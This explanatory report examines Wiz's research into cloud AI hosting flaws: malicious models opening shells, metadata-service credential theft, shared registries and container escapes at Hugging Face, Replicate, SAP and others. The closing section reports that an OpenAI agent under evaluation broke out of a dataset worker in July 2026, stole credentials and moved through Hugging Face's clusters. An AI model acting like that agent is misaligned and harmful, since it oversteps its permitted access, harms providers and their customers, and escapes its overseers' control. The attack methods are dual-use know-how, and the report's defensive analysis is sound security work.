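The fake OpenAI repository came from a lookalike account, and HiddenLayer does not mention a leaked token. An attacker with write access to OpenAI's real account could have added the same script to the genuine repository, and users could not have detected it by checking the publisher's name.

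## Running strangers' models on shared servers

A malicious model usually endangers whoever downloads it. But when Hugging Face runs the model for its users, the model's code runs on Hugging Face's servers, alongside other customers' models and applications. In April 2024, Wiz described the access its researchers gained by uploading a malicious model and a malicious application.

### Why a hosting service runs code it did not write

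Large models need graphics processors (GPUs), which are expensive, so many people use a company that runs models for them. The company's server has to load a model before running it, and loading a pickle file can run code. Wiz noted that Hugging Face would run a pickle model even if the Hub's scanner had marked it as dangerous. Spaces run users' code by design, since each Space is a user's program.

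The company therefore has to assume that some of the code is hostile and confine it. Giving each customer a separate machine would help, but many models sit idle most of the time, so providers save money by putting several customers on one machine.

Services that run many customers' models on shared servers usually separate the customers with containers. A container is a set of programs that the operating system limits to part of the machine: its own files, its own list of running programs and, usually, its own network address. All the containers on a machine share the core of one operating system. A virtual machine imitates a complete computer and runs its own operating system, so it separates customers more strongly, but it uses more memory and starts more slowly.

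Each container starts from an image, a package containing the application and the software it needs. Providers store images in a registry. Kubernetes, a widely used program for managing containers, joins many machines into a cluster and assigns each container to a machine, or node. It also stores passwords and keys (cluster secrets) and supplies them to the containers that need them.

An attacker inside a container can escape by exploiting a flaw in the software that confines it. The attacker may not need to escape if the container can reach something valuable over the network, which is the route Wiz used at Hugging Face.

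### From a copy of GPT-2 to the cluster's secrets

The Wiz researchers copied GPT-2, an old and well-known language model, along with the files that specified how Hugging Face should run it. They changed the copy so that it would open a reverse shell when loaded, uploaded it as a private model and sent it a query through the Inference API. When Hugging Face's server loaded the model, the reverse shell gave the researchers a command line inside the container.

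For convenience, they then made a version that did not need a reverse shell. It responded to ordinary messages as GPT-2 would, but when a message contained a certain keyword, it ran a command and returned the output as its response.

The serious weakness was that the container could reach the cloud's metadata service. Running code in the container was a minor finding, since the service was meant to run models from strangers.

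Cloud companies provide a metadata service at a private network address, where programs can look up details of the machine they are running on. Programs can also get temporary credentials there that prove the machine's identity to the rest of the cloud, so administrators do not have to store a password on every machine. The service does not distinguish between the machine owner's programs and those in a customer's container, so any container that can reach the address can get the machine's credentials.

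Wiz's container ran on Amazon's cloud, and the researchers collected its node's credentials. To exchange them for a token that the cluster would accept, they needed the cluster's name. After a few wrong guesses, they noticed that the node had permission to look up descriptions of Amazon machines, and they found the name in a label in those descriptions.

The token let Wiz act as a node in the cluster, with more privileges than a customer's container should have. The researchers listed the containers in the cluster and read the secrets attached to their own container. They said this proved that an attacker could move further through the cluster, but they did not publish what the secrets gave access to.

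Wiz called the setup a fairly common misconfiguration or insecure default. The company had already based a puzzle in a public hacking game on the same trick.

The fix that Wiz recommended limits how far a reply from Amazon's metadata service can travel. Every packet carries a counter that goes down by one each time a device forwards the packet, and the network discards the packet when the counter reaches zero. In the newer version of the service, a program must first obtain a session token, and administrators can set the counter on the reply carrying that token to one. A program running directly on the machine still receives the reply, but a container with its own network address is one step further away, so the network discards the reply before it arrives.

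Without the session token, the container cannot get the node's credentials, which it needs to get the cluster token that Wiz used to read secrets. The malicious model still runs, but only with its container's own permissions. Using the newer version of the metadata service is not enough by itself, because a higher hop limit lets the reply containing the session token reach the container. A container that shares its machine's network address can receive that reply even with the lower limit.

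### Overwriting other people's Spaces

To run a custom application on Spaces, a user supplies a Dockerfile, which contains instructions for building the application's image. Some instructions run while Hugging Face builds the image, for example to install software. Another names the program to start when the image is ready.

Wiz first put its code in the startup line. The running Space was "quite restrictive and isolated", so the researchers moved their code to the build stage, which they thought might run in a different environment.

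Wiz found an open connection there to an internal registry, where Hugging Face stored the pieces of the image as it built them. The registry also held other customers' images, and Wiz found that it could download and overwrite every image available there.

An attacker could have used this access to put hostile code in somebody else's Space. The owner could not have found it by reading or scanning the repository, because the attacker would have altered an image stored elsewhere and left the repository's code unchanged.

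Wiz recommended that companies require authentication even for internal registries and limit who can reach them. A login stops this attack only if it separates one customer from another, because a malicious build would also have any password that all builds share. Giving each build credentials for only its own image would let the registry reject attempts to replace another customer's image.

### What Wiz showed

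Wiz ran code in its own container, acted as a node, read some secrets and found that it had write access to a shared registry. It gave no example of opening another customer's model, and it did not report replacing anyone's image. This evidence is narrower than the claim in the introduction to its report, where Wiz wrote that it had been able to "compromise the entire service" that ran custom models.

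Wiz was inconsistent about this. It wrote in the introduction that it "could gain" access to other customers' models. In a separate incident summary, it wrote that its researchers were able to gain such access, and extended the claim to Spaces and datasets without offering further evidence.

Wiz also warned that attackers might reach "the millions of private AI models and apps" held by companies that run AI for customers. Wiz was describing the whole industry, not counting what it could reach at Hugging Face.

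Still, the missing demonstration does not mean that an attack would have failed, because responsible researchers have good reason to stop before they open strangers' files or replace working applications. The evidence is stronger for the registry than for the inference service, because Wiz described direct permission to change other customers' images. How much an attacker could have done through the inference service depends on secrets whose contents Wiz did not disclose. Kubernetes is usually set up to let a node read only the secrets of containers assigned to it, so acting as one node would not by itself give access to everything in the cluster.

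### Hugging Face's response

Hugging Face said it had resolved all the issues related to the exploit. It did not list the fixes, but said it had "significantly" divided up and strengthened the parts of its systems where models run.

One of the Wiz products Hugging Face now used looks for known vulnerabilities, and another checks cloud settings for mistakes like the open metadata service. Hugging Face said having the results in one place was useful because it ran several clusters with different cloud companies. It had also built tools on top of Wiz's to repair some problems automatically, mostly in Spaces. According to Wiz, Hugging Face's annual penetration test, in which hired testers attack a company's systems, was under way and would check the repairs.

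These measures are sensible, but neither company had much reason to discuss the remaining weaknesses at length, because Wiz had gained a well-known customer and Hugging Face could present the episode as a partnership.

Hugging Face's post focused on pickle, which the company said was at the core of most of Wiz's research. Pickle was central to the attack on the inference service, but the attack on Spaces needed only a Dockerfile and would still have worked if every model on the Hub had been in safetensors format. Eight weeks after the two companies published their accounts, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion into Spaces secrets, but no published evidence connects it to Wiz's findings.

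### Similar flaws at other companies

Wiz wrote in April 2024 that it did not believe the problem was unique to Hugging Face. It had good grounds for this, because in January it had reported flaws to two other AI services, Replicate and SAP AI Core. When Wiz published the Replicate findings, it said they proved its hypothesis. They support it, but Wiz knew about them before it stated the hypothesis publicly.

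Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* demonstrates cross-tenant access more clearly than the Hugging Face report. It covers Replicate, which, like Hugging Face, runs models that its customers upload. Wiz's container had few permissions, but it shared a network address with another container, which had an open, unencrypted connection to a central queue. The queue held many customers' requests and the models' answers. Wiz did not know the queue's password, but the other container had already logged in, so the researchers inserted their own commands into its connection.

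They tested this by diverting a request from a second account of their own to a server they controlled. They received both the prompt and the model's answer, and showed that they could change the answer. Wiz said an attacker could have reached the prompts and results of all Replicate's customers. Replicate fixed the flaw promptly.

The business-software company SAP offers AI Core, a service for training and running models. AI Core let customers run their own code by design, but a network filter blocked that code from reaching SAP's internal systems. Wiz's *SAPwned* describes how the researchers bypassed the filter by running their code under the filter's own user ID, which was exempt from its rules. Several of the internal systems required no password, and through one of them Wiz gained administrator rights over the whole cluster.

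With those rights, Wiz could read the keys that customers had stored for their accounts at other cloud companies. It demonstrated this with keys from its own SAP account, but it also saw traces of other customers when it listed shared folders of code and training data sorted by customer number. SAP fixed the first flaw in February 2024, but Wiz bypassed the fix within two weeks, and SAP did not finish fixing the problems until May.

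Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP had each made different mistakes in setting up their systems. Wiz next found a flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which many providers used to give containers access to GPUs. The toolkit does part of this work from the host machine, before all the container's restrictions are in place. According to Wiz's technical account, the toolkit checked file locations before using them, but a malicious container image could change what was at a location between the two steps and so gain access to the host's files.

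Ben-Sasson and Riancho of Wiz presented the consequences at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025. At Replicate, the host's files included a password for the central queue, which gave the researchers access again to the system they had reached a different way in 2024. At DigitalOcean, they found credentials for a cluster of more than 700 nodes. Their slides list customers' models, source code and secrets as accessible, though the secret shown was attached to Riancho's own test container.

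The same flaw did less damage elsewhere. According to a summary of an earlier talk, Ben-Sasson and Riancho's *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2025), the flaw affected more than ten cloud providers, but the researchers got no access to other customers on Microsoft's Azure. A provider can therefore run vulnerable software and still keep its customers apart if it has another barrier behind the container.

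Ben-Sasson and Riancho recommended such a barrier, using virtual machines or a hardened container system such as Google's gVisor. But gVisor needs to be used with some care, because Wiz had found that the Nvidia flaw affected gVisor too. Software updates help only until someone finds another flaw. Nvidia's first fix was incomplete, and in 2025 Wiz reported another critical flaw in the toolkit that let a malicious container take full control of its host.

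Nearly all this evidence comes from Wiz, which chose the services to examine and has not published a list of those where it found nothing. Palo Alto Networks, a competing security company, provides some support. Its research group, Unit 42, found two related flaws at Google, one involving a customer's custom job and the other a malicious model. Wiz was right that Hugging Face was not a special case, but the findings do not show what share of AI services had the problem.

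### The intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, an intruder took much the same route through Hugging Face's systems as Wiz had, but started with a dataset instead of a model. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that the dataset ran code on a worker, a container that processes uploaded data. The intruder then gained access to the host machine, took cloud and cluster credentials, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. According to ZenML, which makes software for running AI systems, the intruder used the metadata service to impersonate nodes, as Wiz had, and found one credential with administrator rights over several clusters. Protecting the inference service in 2024 would not necessarily have protected the machines that processed datasets. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces. In a later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More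 on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), it said the only customer content the intruder had accessed was five datasets, apparently related to a test of hacking ability. By then, OpenAI (2026) had announced that the intruder was a combination of its own models, which it had been evaluating on that test. Hugging Face closed the flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilt the affected nodes, replaced the stolen credentials and set stricter rules for what its clusters would run.
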